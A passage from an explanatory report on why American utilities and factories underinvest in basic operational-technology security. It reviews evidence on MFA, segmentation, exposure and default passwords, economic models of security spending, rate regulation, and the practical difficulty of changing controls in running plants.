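Spending has gone up. Half of the organisations in the 2025 SANS survey had installed or expanded tools for inventory and network visibility in the previous year, nearly half had done the same for remote access with multi-factor authentication (MFA), and about a third had worked on segmentation. The main reasons were compliance rules and news of attacks.

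There are signs that segmentation is working better. In an annual survey by the firewall maker Fortinet, the share of respondents who said intruders had compromised both their IT and OT systems fell from 60 percent in 2025 to a quarter in 2026. That is the lowest share since 2022, according to CISO Community's *OT security matures but visibility lags behind* (2026), which credits better separation between IT and OT. But the share of organisations reporting one to nine intrusions rose from 47 to 71 percent over the same year. If companies are now noticing many small office break-ins that they used to miss, the proportion of intrusions that reach the plant would fall even if the networks had not changed.

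*OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that 34 percent of organisations in the 2026 SANS survey had an incident in the past year, up from 22 percent in 2025. Misuse of logins shared between IT and OT, which separate accounts are meant to prevent, was one of the two most common types of incident, along with ransomware. Only 13 percent of organisations could trace an attack from the first office login to its effect on equipment, the same share as a year earlier. Detection slowed for the first time in the survey's history, with 41 percent of incidents found within a day, down from more than half.

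Some of this is probably due to a change in the sample. The number of respondents doubled between the two editions, and the share reporting theft of intellectual property rose from 6 to 31 percent. Theft is unlikely to have increased that much in twelve months, so a different mix of companies is a more likely explanation.

Fortinet's respondents also rated themselves lower than before. According to CISO Community, 17 percent now place themselves at level 1 of Fortinet's maturity scale, up from 5 percent a year earlier, and the share at level 2 has about doubled to 27 percent. Fortinet's *2026 State of OT and Cybersecurity Report* (2026) attributes this to organisations seeing their weaknesses more clearly, not to weaker defences. If that is right, earlier surveys overstated how much was in place, and some real progress since 2022 will have appeared as decline.

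### What MFA prevents in office networks

The best evidence that any basic control works concerns MFA on ordinary business accounts. *How Effective Is Multifactor Authentication at Deterring Cyberattacks?* (Meyer et al., 2023) studied accounts with suspicious activity in Azure Active Directory, Microsoft's login service for business customers. Staff reviewed accounts by hand to see whether an intruder had got in. The researchers then applied the benchmark-multiplier method, which epidemiologists use to estimate the size of a hidden population from a part they can count.

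Microsoft researchers estimated that MFA cut the risk of compromise by 99.22 percent overall, and by 98.56 percent for accounts whose passwords had already leaked. Dedicated phone apps protected accounts better than text messages, but text messages were still far better than no MFA. Microsoft sells the service they studied. MFA was also not assigned at random, so organisations that turn it on may be more careful in other ways, though an effect this large would remain even if that bias were considerable.

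Protecting a whole organisation is harder than protecting one account. *Using Data to Prioritize Cybersecurity Investments* (2023), by the insurance broker Marsh McLennan, compared clients' answers to a security questionnaire with their insurance claims. Organisations with broad MFA were about 1.4 times less likely to suffer a successful attack than those without it, a much smaller effect than Microsoft found. Organisations that hardened their systems, by switching off unneeded functions and applying secure settings, were about 5.6 times less likely to suffer one.

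The two MFA results are compatible. An intruder with a list of leaked passwords can try all of them, and a company that uses MFA on 990 of its 1,000 accounts still has ten that need only a password. Attackers got into Colonial Pipeline through one such account. Attackers also get in through software flaws, which MFA does not block. Questionnaire answers are also only yes or no, so a company with MFA on email but not on its vendors' connections may well have answered yes.

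Woods and Seymour (2023), in *Evidence-Based Cybersecurity Policy?*, reviewed academic and industry studies of this kind and similarly found that MFA protects individual accounts well but that patchy use undermines it across an organisation. Managing the attack surface, meaning finding and reducing what outsiders can reach, performed most consistently, followed by prompt patching. They concluded that how well an organisation applies a control matters more than whether it has the control at all. They therefore argue that laws requiring specific controls are unlikely to reduce risk, and that governments should help organisations to run their security better.

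The evidence supports the first half of that argument better than the second. It gives good reason to distrust a rule that an owner can satisfy by ticking a box. But a rule that required MFA on every remote login, with inspectors testing the logins, would address the problem the studies found. None of the studies compared mandates backed by inspection with voluntary support, so they don't show which works better.

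### Insurance claims and Cyber Essentials

Insurers can see which policyholders suffer losses and have a financial reason to learn which weaknesses lead to them. In its *2024 Cyber Claims Report*, the insurer Coalition found that policyholders with a particular Cisco firewall exposed to the internet were nearly five times as likely to make a claim in 2023 as those without. This is consistent with the high ranking Woods and Seymour gave to reducing the attack surface, and with the Polish wind farms, where the exposed device was also the firewall. The comparison does not isolate the device's effect, however, because companies that run older remote-access equipment may also be larger or slower to patch. Coalition also has a commercial interest in the finding, since it sells scanning services that look for such devices.

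The United Kingdom has the longest-running scheme for certifying basic controls. Cyber Essentials, launched in 2014, covers firewalls, secure settings, software updates, user access and malware protection. The government's most quoted figure is that certified organisations make 92 percent fewer insurance claims than the rest. Organisations choose whether to get certified, so some of the difference must come from the kind of organisation that applies, but this selection effect would have to be very strong to explain all of it.

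A laboratory study with a cleaner design found a similar result. Researchers led by Jose Such at Lancaster University examined whether attacks through 200 known vulnerabilities would succeed on typical small-business networks with and without the scheme's controls. The controls stopped or limited the great majority. The study covered common attacks over the internet by people using existing tools, but not attacks by a determined state group or an insider.

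### What is known about plants

All of the studies above concern email accounts, office computers and business networks. The MFA result should apply nearly as well to the gateway through which a technician logs in to a plant, because the gateway is an ordinary login page, usually running on ordinary software, but it does not apply to the PLC behind the gateway.

There is little direct evidence from plants of how much the controls prevent, because serious attacks are rare, companies seldom publish the details, and no one can remove protection from half a country's substations as an experiment. Some of the best evidence comes from comparing computers within a single incident. The attack on the Polish substations was close to a natural experiment, because the same intruders tried similar computers on the same day and got into only those with default passwords. But the comparison covers a few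 dozen sites and one group of attackers, who might have tried harder to get into the other computers if default passwords had not worked elsewhere.

The July 2026 attacks on American water systems also support removing devices from the internet. Attackers targeted a little over 100 systems that month, and the country has more than 40,000 exposed industrial hosts, so the odds for any one device were perhaps 1 in 400. An owner could leave a modem exposed for years without trouble. Cheaper, faster attack tools would raise those odds. CISA warned on 30 November that new AI attack frameworks let attackers try more targets in less time. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT* (2026), a consultant's commentary on that alert, argues that this year's incidents involved reachable devices more than unpatched ones, and that exposure is the one thing plant owners can fix on their own schedule.

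The evidence for segmentation is weaker. According to the SANS Institute's summary of Dragos's 2026 report, similar intrusions were slower, noisier and easier to manage in plants with what Dragos calls defensible architecture. Engineers would expect this, but the finding is a judgement from casework, with no effect size. Palo Alto Networks' *Intelligence-Driven Active Defense Report 2026* (2026), written with Siemens and the Idaho National Laboratory, draws on data from more than 61,000 firewalls in industrial environments and concludes that threats usually appear and persist well before they reach the plant. If so, defenders have time to notice threats, and a barrier between office and plant could block them, but the firewall data does not show how often such barriers work.

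The only figure on whether mandates reduce harm in plants comes from the 2025 SANS survey. Regulated sites had about as many incidents as unregulated ones but roughly half the financial losses and safety effects, which would be consistent with controls that limit how far intruders get but don't keep them out. But the comparison rests on very few cases. If all 330 respondents answered, the 22 percent that had an incident come to about 73 organisations. Of those incidents, 13 percent led to financial losses or data compromise and 8 percent to a safety or reliability risk. That is about nine cases of the first and six of the second, split between regulated and unregulated sites, so one or two different answers would change the result considerably. Regulated companies also tend to be larger, and a large company can absorb an incident that would badly hurt a small one.

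In the table, "strong" means studies have measured a large effect, and "moderate" means there is consistent evidence from real attacks but no reliable measurement of the effect. The adoption figures come from different groups and years, so they can't be compared across rows.

| Control | Share of operators that have it | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Asset inventory | About a third of large organisations have a complete one (GAO's 2026 count; surveys reported by MeriTalk and Pogorelec); small utilities unknown | Weak and indirect: it stops nothing itself, but the other controls depend on it |
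| MFA on remote access | At most a third at every entrance (Christopher); more have it on some | Strong for office accounts and probably for plant gateways; none for PLCs |
| Network segmentation | Unknown; 13 percent of OT segments are fully isolated (Kovacs) | Moderate: casework and incident reports, no measured effect |
| No devices exposed to the internet | Unknown; more than 40,000 exposed hosts in the US (Censys) | Moderate for plants, with support from office insurance claims |
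| No default passwords | Unknown; EPA inspectors found them at water systems | Moderate: the Polish substations and the Unitronics attacks |

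## Why owners spend too little on security

Some basic controls are cheap, and the evidence that they work is fairly good, yet many owners do without them. Economists who study security attribute much of this to incentives. The owner pays for the protection, but customers and neighbours bear much of the damage when it fails.

### Losses that fall on other people

The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as weak technology. For example, when a customer disputed a cash machine withdrawal in the United States, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud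 even though they spent less on security. In general, Anderson expected trouble wherever the party that could protect a system was not the one that suffered when it failed.

Economists call a cost that one party's decision imposes on others an externality. Colonial Pipeline's shutdown produced a large one. *Cyber security of OT networks* (2025), a survey of attacks on industrial systems, describes the ransom as trivial compared with the disruption to the region's fuel supply, and drivers and filling stations bore much of that disruption. A water utility is even better protected from the consequences of its own failures. It keeps most of its income during a boil-water notice because its customers have no other supplier, while households boil their water and restaurants may have to close.

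Damage also spreads from one owner's network to another's. The intruders who stopped the smaller Polish heat plant came in through a wind farm's router, and the wind farm's operator presumably had no financial reason to protect a heat plant. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian's point that home computer users might happily pay $100 to protect their own machines, but hardly $1 to stop those machines from attacking Amazon. *Information Security Economics*, a later survey of the field, compares an insecure computer on the internet to a coal fire, whose owner doesn't pay for the smoke. Dykstra and Yurcik (2026) argue in *Applying Public Health Systematic Approaches to Cybersecurity* that each organisation buys too little security because some of the benefit goes to others, who pay nothing for it.

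### The Gordon-Loeb model

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out how much a company should spend if it counts only its own losses. Their model has four quantities:

- v is the chance that an attack succeeds if the owner spends nothing more on security.
- L is the potential loss, meaning the cost of a successful attack multiplied by the chance that anyone attacks at all.
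- z is the extra spending on security.
- a measures how much protection each dollar buys.

In the simplest version of the model, spending z dollars on security lowers the chance of a successful attack from v to v/(az + 1). If v = 0.2 and a = 0.00001 per dollar, the first $100,000 halves the chance from 20 to 10 percent, but the next $100,000 lowers it only to about 6.7 percent.

The owner's net gain is the expected loss avoided minus the money spent, or (v − v/(az + 1))L − z. It is largest at the point where one more dollar of spending saves exactly one dollar of expected loss, which gives the best level of spending:

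z* = (√(avL) − 1)/a

The first dollar spent on security saves avL dollars. If avL is 1 or less, that dollar saves no more than it costs, so the best amount to spend is zero. With the numbers above, this happens whenever L is $500,000 or less.

| Whose loss counts | Potential loss L | Best spending | Chance that an attack then succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| An owner who bears little of the damage | $400,000 | $0 | 20% |
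| An owner who bears more of it | $1 million | about $41,000 | 14% |
| Everyone affected | $10 million | about $347,000 | 4.5% |

Suppose an attack on one plant would cost society $10 million, of which the owner would bear $1 million. Raising security spending from $41,000 to $347,000 would cut society's expected loss by about $967,000, far more than the extra $306,000 spent. But the owner's own expected loss would fall by only about $97,000, leaving the owner about $209,000 worse off. Changing the owner's decision would take a penalty or subsidy of roughly that size.

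Because L includes the chance of an attack, it rises as attacks become more common. If cheaper AI-written tools doubled the number of attacks, the owner with $400,000 at stake would have $800,000 at stake and would spend about $26,000 instead of nothing. More attacks should therefore lead owners to spend more, but they would still spend less than is best for society.

### What the numbers depend on

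The value of *a* comes from an illustration by Gordon and Loeb and is not a measurement. They also warn that the model is not meant for national or public assets, or for catastrophic losses. It assumes an owner who is indifferent to risk, for whom a certain loss of $1,000 is no worse than a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $1 million. An owner who feared ruin would spend more. The example above shows how the owner's decision differs from society's, but it is not suitable for setting a utility's budget.

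The zero in the first row of the table depends on the formula. Gordon and Loeb also consider a curve on which the chance of a successful attack falls to v raised to the power az + 1. With the same inputs, the best levels of spending are about $16,000, $73,000 and $216,000. The owner now spends something, but still far less than society would want. Gordon and Loeb proved that the best level of spending rises with L on every curve that meets their conditions, chiefly that each extra dollar buys some protection but less than the one before, so the gap remains under other formulas that meet them.

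On the second curve, it can also be rational to spend nothing on protecting a very vulnerable system. With $400,000 at stake, spending pays only if v is between about 0.1 and 0.7. This fits the kind of case Gordon and Loeb had in mind, such as a secret that is already half public. It doesn't fit a PLC on the open internet well, because the PLC is very vulnerable but disconnecting it is cheap and effective.

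Fixed costs matter more for small utilities. In the model, an owner already has some security staff and can buy protection a dollar at a time. The owner in the example, with $1 million at stake, gains only about $17,000 after costs by spending the best amount. If a consultant charges $20,000 to inspect the site before any work can start, that owner does better to spend nothing. The fee would hardly affect the decision for society, which has $10 million at stake.

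Gordon and Loeb found that the best spending never exceeds about 37 percent of the expected loss on either of the curves in their model, and they left open whether that limit was universal. Willemson showed in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* that it is not, by building a curve that meets all their conditions and calls for up to 50 percent. When he relaxed one condition, the figure approached 100 percent. He also saw no reason to assume that either original curve matches any real system.

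Other critics object that the model holds the threat constant, whereas attackers respond to what defenders do. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who also weighs costs and gains, and finds that the original model generally recommends too little investment. *Cyber-Security Investment in the Context of Disruptive Technologies* (Percia David, Mermoud and Gilliard, 2021) extends the model over several periods and finds that spending less now can be the best choice when a change in technology is coming.

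*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) challenges the idea of underspending more directly. It argues that when attackers choose the weakest target, owners together spend too much on private defence, because each owner's spending partly serves to divert attacks to others. It also argues, by analogy rather than from its model, that owners spend too little on sharing warning signs with one another. The overspending argument probably applies better to criminals choosing which company to extort than to the July 2026 water attacks. Scanning lets an attacker try every exposed device, so one utility disconnecting its devices would have done little to send the attackers elsewhere.

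### Federal help and buyers who cannot judge security

An owner's share of the loss also shrinks if it expects a rescue. In the example, an owner that faces a $1 million loss but expects the federal government to cover 60 percent has $400,000 at stake and spends nothing. Economists call this moral hazard, and Anderson lists it among the ideas that help explain insecurity. There is little evidence that utilities reason this way, and CISA's advice and technical help would cover little of a utility's bill for damage. Expecting a rescue is probably a smaller cause of underspending than the losses that fall on others.

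Owners who do want to spend may have trouble telling good security from bad. Anderson compares the problem to the economist George Akerlof's example of a used-car market, in which 100 good cars are worth $3,000 each, 100 bad ones are worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers can tell them apart. Buyers offer the average, $2,000. The owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, and once buyers notice that only bad cars are for sale, the price falls to $1,000. Similarly, a utility manager who can't tell which of two remote-access products is more secure has little reason to pay extra for the better one.

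Independent testing could help, but Anderson found that its incentives are bad too. Under an international scheme called the Common Criteria, the vendor pays for the evaluation, so it can choose the most lenient evaluator. Many managers buy from a big supplier, which protects them from blame if something goes wrong.

In the Gordon-Loeb example, if half of the owner's money goes on products that do nothing, the value of a falls by half. For the owner with $1 million at stake, avL falls from 2 to 1, and the best amount to spend drops to zero. This could explain why some owners distrust security products, and why contractors were able to sell similar insecure set-ups to several of the July victims. It explains much less about default passwords, since changing one requires no purchase.

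### Getting the money back through rates

Private utilities usually cannot raise their prices to cover a new firewall without approval from a state commission, which decides what they may charge in a proceeding called a rate case. *The Power of Accounting* (Brockbank, Ha and colleagues, 2025) explains that a utility's allowed revenue is the value of its approved assets multiplied by a permitted rate of return, plus its operating expenses. At a return of 8 percent, $1 million of equipment earns about $80,000 in its first year. If the utility spends that $1 million on people to watch the network instead, it can recover the cost but earns no return.

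Utilities have a reason to prefer spending on things they can own when regulators let them earn a return on capital but not on operating expenses. Economists call this bias the Averch-Johnson effect. Much security work is labour, such as walking the site to list equipment or reviewing old firewall rules. Gordon and Loeb remarked in 2002 that firms treat too large a share of security costs as operating expenses, although much of that spending resembles long-term investment.

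Brockbank and colleagues tested the effect on cloud computing, which commissions had rarely allowed utilities to count as an asset. Changes in accounting standards made approval easier, and utilities asked for it more often from 2018. They compared 41 utilities that they estimated had received approval with 15 that had apparently not asked. After approval, the 41 spent more on cloud computing, had shorter power cuts and paid lower fines for breaking NERC's security standards. The result suggests that accounting rules affect utilities' decisions, but it is weaker evidence about security, because cloud software is not one of the basic controls and lower fines could reflect better paperwork.

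Recovering security costs can also be slow. Under the Oklahoma Administrative Code, a gas utility can recover these costs only after incurring them, and must normally first prove that it followed the state's rules on security spending. Once the commission approves, the utility does earn a return on its capital spending. In Tennessee, utilities must petition to recover any required security costs that their rates don't already cover, according to the Tennessee Public Utility Commission's *Cost Recovery for Cybersecurity Investment*.

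Customers' representatives may contest security costs even after a commission has allowed them. In Pennsylvania, the state's consumer advocate went to court over a water company's recovery of extra security costs from the period after 11 September 2001. The opinion in *Popowsky v. Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission* (2005) came more than three years after the attacks. Commissions and advocates do have good reason to look closely, because a utility that could immediately pass on every dollar and earn a return on it would be tempted to spend too much.

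Rate cases cannot explain the security gaps at most small utilities, because many never go through one. Vermont Law School (2024) cites a 2008 count in which 16 states did not regulate electric cooperatives at all and only 14 regulated their rates. Where the state does not regulate rates, a cooperative's board or a town council usually sets them. Some people Vermont Law School interviewed thought this let small utilities respond faster than large ones, if they had the money and skills.

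### Councils and water bills

Cities and towns pay more than 98 percent of the cost of building and running public water and wastewater systems, according to the consumer website DrinkTap. Most of that money comes from customers' bills, at rates that elected officials often have to approve. Hansen and Mullin (2022), in *Barriers to water infrastructure investment*, surveyed 525 city and county officials from 49 states about spending on drinking water. The officials worried most about the debt their governments would take on and whether residents could afford higher bills. They also feared that voters would punish a rate increase.

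The survey was about pipes and treatment plants. Invitations went to 14,440 officials, and those who chose to answer may have cared more about the subject than most. Persuading voters to fund cybersecurity is probably even harder, because residents can see a burst main but don't notice when a separated network prevents an attack.

Security also competes with other expenses. In a survey by the American Water Works Association, 30 percent of utility executives said they were struggling to cover their costs from rates and charges. The association's president, Heather Collins, lists cybersecurity among the costs that are making water less affordable, alongside newly discovered contaminants and climate resilience.

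The cost per customer depends heavily on the utility's size. The $347,000 in the example is a one-off $29 per customer for a utility with 12,000 customers, about the average size for a public electric utility, but $289 per customer for a village system with 1,200. A village would probably have less to lose as well, but the cost of an inspection or a firewall doesn't fall in proportion to the size of the town. Affordability is therefore a convincing explanation for low spending by very small systems, but a weak one for cities.

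Voters may also be more willing to pay than councils think. In an industry-backed poll, reported in Contractor's *Americans Support More Water Infrastructure Investment, New Survey Finds*, more than 66 percent said their local systems needed more funding, though agreeing with that is easier than paying a higher bill. *Inefficiencies in Local Infrastructure*, by Bodéré, Brancaccio and Kang, provides better evidence from municipal water utilities in California. Places with weaker electoral competition had more polluted water and used less public investment aid. If fear of voters were the main obstacle, safe incumbents should have invested more. A likely reason they didn't is that voters reward improvements they can notice, such as cleaner water, which again puts security at a disadvantage because voters are less likely to notice it.

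### Other explanations

Owners might have judged, correctly, that security advice is not worth following. Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research made this case for ordinary computer users in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009), which argues that advice is worth following only if the harm it prevents exceeds the effort it takes. If an attack hits 1 percent of users a year and each victim loses ten hours, the advice against it should take each user no more than about one second a day. Most advice fails that test. Herley also found 51 tips in one set of federal advice, each leading to at least a page of text, and small utilities face a similar volume of guidance.

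For plants, the result of Herley's test depends on whose time counts. Suppose an operator needs an hour to disconnect a modem, and the chance of an attack is 1 in 400, roughly the odds for an exposed device in July 2026. If an attack would mean 100 hours of running the plant by hand, disconnecting the modem saves the staff a quarter of an hour on average, so it isn't worth their time. But if 5,000 residents would each spend half an hour boiling water, disconnecting it saves the town more than six hours on average. Herley's argument and the externality argument therefore both imply that the owner has too little reason to disconnect the modem. His conclusion that security advice does more harm than good applies to some items on a long checklist, but not to disconnecting the modem.

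Managers may also misjudge the risk. Most of the officials in Hansen and Mullin's survey had little concern about their own systems, and some doubted that they needed to invest. Some victims of the July attacks did not know that their equipment was online. But ignorance doesn't seem to be the whole problem, because the surveyed officials who worried more about the condition of their infrastructure also worried more about the cost of investing, and they more often represented poor communities. Better information would help owners who don't know that a modem connects their equipment to the internet, but owners would still need money for repairs.

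Price is a weaker explanation for the limited use of free help. Vermont Law School reports that a federally funded programme for electric cooperatives held six free security summits in 2017, and only 152 of more than 900 cooperatives took part. The American Public Power Association, which represents municipal utilities, had $7.5 million in federal money for a similar programme, part of it to help members buy security technology. It paid out the money more slowly than planned because utilities first wanted help assessing their security.

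These figures are several years old, and attending a summit can take away one of a utility's two operators for the day. An owner with little to lose might also skip a summit for the reasons in the Gordon-Loeb model. The slow spending is clearer evidence of a shortage of skills, since the utilities wanted help but were not yet ready to buy anything. A grant for a firewall is of little use to such a town until someone has listed the equipment it is meant to protect.

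## Why the controls are hard to install in working plants

Even an owner with enough money must install the controls in a plant that cannot simply shut down. A water system must keep its pumps running while someone rearranges its network, and some controllers on that network have been in service for decades. Engineers therefore judge a security measure partly by what it might break. Their caution is well founded for some of the basic controls but much harder to defend for others.

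### Asset inventory

An office IT department can list its computers with a scanner, a program that contacts every address on the network and probes each machine that answers for details. Office computers handle this easily, but an old PLC has a small processor designed to exchange messages with a few known machines, and a burst of unfamiliar traffic can freeze it or disturb the program that runs the pump. NIST tells owners to use extreme caution with these scans and to save them for planned outages whenever possible.

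Passive monitoring is safer because it sends nothing to the devices and so can't disrupt them. A technician connects a sensor to a network switch, which sends it a copy of the traffic, and software identifies the devices from their messages, often including their maker and firmware version. This often takes days because the software has to wait for each device to transmit. It misses devices that stay silent, such as a standby controller that has not run that week, and it normally can't read encrypted messages.

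Cost also limits the use of sensors. Each sensor covers only the part of the network it is connected to, so a plant with many separate segments needs many sensors. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), a guide to using strict access checks in plants, warns that covering every segment may cost too much and suggests starting with the largest or most important ones. A plant that has segmented its network well therefore pays more for an automatic inventory than one that hasn't.

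Some tools combine the two methods by listening first, then querying each known device for more information in its own protocol, which NIST regards as a safer form of active scanning. Staff still have to walk the site. CISA and its partners list 14 high-priority details to record for each device, including how critical it is, which someone who knows the plant has to judge.

Both kinds of scan can miss a cellular modem in a pump house. Suppose a contractor fitted one to the station's PLC years ago so that he could fix faults from home. His connection runs from the phone network through the modem to the PLC and never crosses the control-room switch where the sensor is. An active scan covers only the addresses the utility knows about, which don't include the modem's. The utility could find the modem through its phone bills if it pays for the line, but if the line is on the contractor's account,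 someone has to ask him or open the cabinet.

### Network segmentation

A firewall between two zones should block everything its rules don't allow, so engineers first have to list every connection the plant needs. Everyday connections show up within hours, but others appear only when a standby pump starts or the accounts department collects the year's production figures. Rules written after one quiet week would block them. CISA similarly advises giving monitoring software a learning period long enough to cover every way the plant operates.

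The engineers then choose how to separate the zones. New cables and switches separate them most completely. Where these cost too much, NIST suggests virtual networks, which modern switches can create through their settings. On an eight-port switch, for example, the devices on ports 1 to 4 can form one network and those on ports 5 to 8 another. However, one wrong setting can join the two networks again.

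Moving a device to a new zone often means giving it a new network address. Staff must then update every operator screen, server and neighbouring controller that uses the old address, and sometimes the control program.

CISA wants a formal review before any such change. Engineers check that the change will work, and safety staff look for effects on the safety systems. Others check that the new equipment fits the cabinet and its power supply, estimate the upkeep, and ask operations for an outage if the work needs one. Once a manager approves, technicians make a full backup before and after the change. The backup can be difficult because some controllers save only part of their settings and others have no backup function.

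Installing a control may have to wait for a shutdown. If a factory stops for maintenance once a year and a firewall arrives a week too late, its installation is delayed by a year.

After the move, engineers have to show that the safety functions still work. If high pressure in one zone is supposed to close a valve in another, they simulate the high reading and check that the valve closes in time. The IEC 61850 standard for electrical substations allows certain protection messages only 3 milliseconds from end to end, according to Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on*, which reports on interviews CISA held with operators in five sectors. The operators raised that limit as an objection to adding digital signatures, but a firewall between the sending and receiving devices would also use up some of that time. Engineers can avoid the firewall delay by keeping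 both devices in one zone.

The operators CISA interviewed found segmentation easier to justify than secure protocols because its cost was more predictable. Delay and the risk of interrupting operations are probably bigger obstacles to segmentation than the price of the equipment.

### MFA

PLCs seldom support MFA, partly because most of their commands come from other machines. When a control server reads a pump's pressure every five seconds, no person is there to approve each request. Secure versions of the industrial protocols, which have existed since the early 2000s, solve this problem by attaching a digital signature to every message to prove who sent it. Operators told CISA that upgrading a component to support these protocols can cost as much as the component itself did, sometimes with a licence fee on top.

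Control-room operators often log in through one account that the whole shift shares. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, calls shared accounts extremely common in manufacturing. Sharing lets an operator stop a pump during an alarm without waiting to unlock a screen that the previous shift left locked. A second login factor is hard to add to a shared account, because a code sent to one operator's phone is useless to the others after she goes home.

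CISA notes that plants commonly use physical access as a second authentication factor. An operator might need a badge to enter the control room and a password to log in. The locked door doesn't stop an intruder who reaches the same account over the network. Former employees also still know a shared password, so the owner has to change it each time someone leaves.

Engineers worry most about a login step that fails during an emergency. If the server that checks second factors is on the office network and ransomware shuts that network down, operators could lose access to their control screens when they need them. CISA treats emergency access as non-negotiable. It recommends written procedures and, where necessary, "break-glass" accounts, which skip the usual checks, expire soon after use and leave a detailed record. It also tells owners to keep the plant's login system separate from the office's.

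For remote users, the usual solution is to require multifactor authentication at a gateway, or jump host, and make it the only way in from outside. A technician from a pump manufacturer, for example, logs in with a password and a code from his phone, then opens a second connection from the gateway to the equipment he is repairing. The owner can limit his access to agreed hours.

Approval has to be quick, though. CISA warns that slow approval encourages people to set up their own connections, such as an unrecorded modem. Old protocols also remain unprotected on the plant side of the gateway, so an intruder who gets past it can still send commands to the PLCs. The gateway software has flaws too, and the attacks on the Polish wind farms show why CISA wants owners to patch it more often than the equipment behind it.

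### Equipment that nobody owns

Every step so far needs someone responsible for taking it, but OT may have no clear owner. Greig (2026), in *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules*, reports on a paper about federal buildings by the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group. Its policy director, Michael Garcia, says OT lies in a gray zone between the chief information officer and facilities management, and that "when no one owns it, no one secures it." An engineer at the security firm Elisity says the facilities team is typically responsible for the chillers, badge readers and power systems, while the chief information officer is responsible for the network they run on. The facilities manager may not know that a chiller is online, and the network team may not feel entitled to disconnect it.

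Signed messages depend on digital certificates, which must be renewed before they expire. The operators CISA interviewed maintain the field devices while security teams run the certificate system, and neither group always has full responsibility for renewals. The operators feared that an expired certificate could cause a device to reject a critical safety message. Some considered ignoring expiry dates at first and enforcing them once they trusted the system.

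The coalition proposes naming one accountable official in each agency. This costs almost nothing and settles who decides when security and uptime conflict, but it doesn't give the official any staff. In a town water department, one person may already be responsible for everything.

### Integrators, contracts and scarce staff

Many small owners rely on an integrator, a company that designs, installs and maintains control systems for its customers. An integrator serving 40 small towns has good reasons to use one design for all of them. Its technicians know the layout wherever they go, they carry the same spare parts, and each town pays less than it would for its own design. But if the design includes an exposed modem, all 40 towns have one. The similar set-ups that the FBI and EPA noticed among July's victims probably arose this way. CISA had warned in 2025 that service providers and manufacturers'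 default settings can introduce such weaknesses, and advised owners to raise this with those companies.

Repetition also makes the repair easier to plan, because the integrator has to work out a safer design only once. Somebody must still pay for 40 visits. Each town without an integrator has to work out its own safer design.

Owners still depend on the integrator after installation. The integrator may hold the passwords, the licensed engineering software and the only good copy of the control program, so a town that wants to change a setting has to book a visit. CISA says that warranties also often forbid owners to install software on a device unless the parties agreed to it at purchase, which can keep security software off the machine. Owners can usually work within this limit by putting a monitor on the network or a firewall in front of the machine, since neither alters the machine itself.

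Few people understand both networks and pumps. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, wrote after the July attacks that many of the small towns facing foreign attackers have no dedicated security staff and little money, according to ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls*. Jim Richberg of the firewall maker Fortinet told Food Manufacturing that small utilities make up 81 percent of public water systems and that many need outside experts, paid or volunteer. Volunteers from the DEF CON Franklin project already help some. A volunteer can find an exposed modem in an afternoon, but the utility also needs ongoing support in case the replacement fails.

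### A small water system, a power company and a factory

Small water systems have the easiest technical job but the fewest people to do it. Braham, Minnesota, has about 1,700 residents. The July attack disabled its computer controls and stopped its well and treatment plant, and public works crews had the plant running again in about two hours, according to Tenable's *Coordinated "cyberattack" on U.S. water utilities*. Plymouth, also in Minnesota, has about 80,000 residents and an IT division, which disconnected the equipment that used cellular links. A system of Braham's size doesn't need a monitoring product to list its equipment, because a few visits would be enough to list everything. Its main difficulty is finding the time and someone who knows what to look for.

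Large power companies have specialists. Duke Energy and Pacific Gas & Electric, for example, helped CISA develop its inventory guide. But their size slows them down. A crew that surveys two substations a day needs 300 working days, more than a year, to cover 600 substations, and by then the first entries in the inventory are out of date. Large companies also use protection messages that leave only milliseconds for security checks. Unlike most small utilities, though, they can test a change at one substation or in a laboratory before repeating it elsewhere.

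Factories are hard to secure partly because one line may contain machines from a dozen makers, each with its own controller, warranty and remote support. Many of these devices can't store a certificate, so the network has to identify them in other ways. The Cloud Security Alliance suggests tying each one to a fixed network address or a particular switch port, and limiting a vendor's access to the time and task of a repair. Managers also resist any change that could stop production, because the factory may not recover the output it loses in even an hour. But many factories can stop a line at a weekend, whereas a water system has to run continuously.

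### What old equipment prevents, and what it does not

Old controllers cannot support some security measures, but the measures that would have stopped most of the recent attacks need no support from the controller.

| Measure | On an old controller | What the owner can do |
|---|---|---|
| MFA on the controller itself | Seldom possible | Put MFA on a gateway in front |
| Signed messages | Often needs an upgrade that can cost as much as the device | Send the old protocol through a secure tunnel between sites |
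| Changing a password written into the software | Impossible | Limit which computers can reach the device and watch its logins |
| Full active scan | Risky while the plant runs | Monitor passively, visit the site, and scan during an outage |
| Changing a default password | Usually possible | Change it, record it, and update any screen that stores it |
| Removing internet exposure | Possible whatever the device's age | Unplug the modem or route it through a gateway |

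Operators fairly object to the last row because they use the modem. Suppose it saves a 40-minute round trip to a pump station twice a week. Unplugging it would add about 70 hours of driving a year, which costs nearly $2,800 at $40 an hour. Security engineers usually recommend keeping the remote access but moving it behind a gateway, which makes sense for this utility if the gateway costs less each year than the driving. Where nobody uses the connection any more, unplugging it adds no driving.

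Changing a password carries some risk, though less than many operators fear. An operator screen that stores the old password may lose contact with the PLC, and staff who misplace the new one can lock themselves out. In July CISA told utilities to keep a clean backup of each PLC's program in case an attacker had changed the password, and the same backup helps after a staff mistake. Christopher Hills of the security company BeyondTrust told Food Manufacturing that steps such as replacing default passwords do not depend on modern equipment. That is true of nearly all devices, and a careful technician can do the work at the next routine visit.

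Leaving a PLC's key switch in the "run" position is another inexpensive protection, but the integrator can then no longer update the program from its office and has to send someone to turn the key. The FBI and EPA advise owners to check the program before turning the switch to "run", because that position also locks in any changes an intruder may have made.

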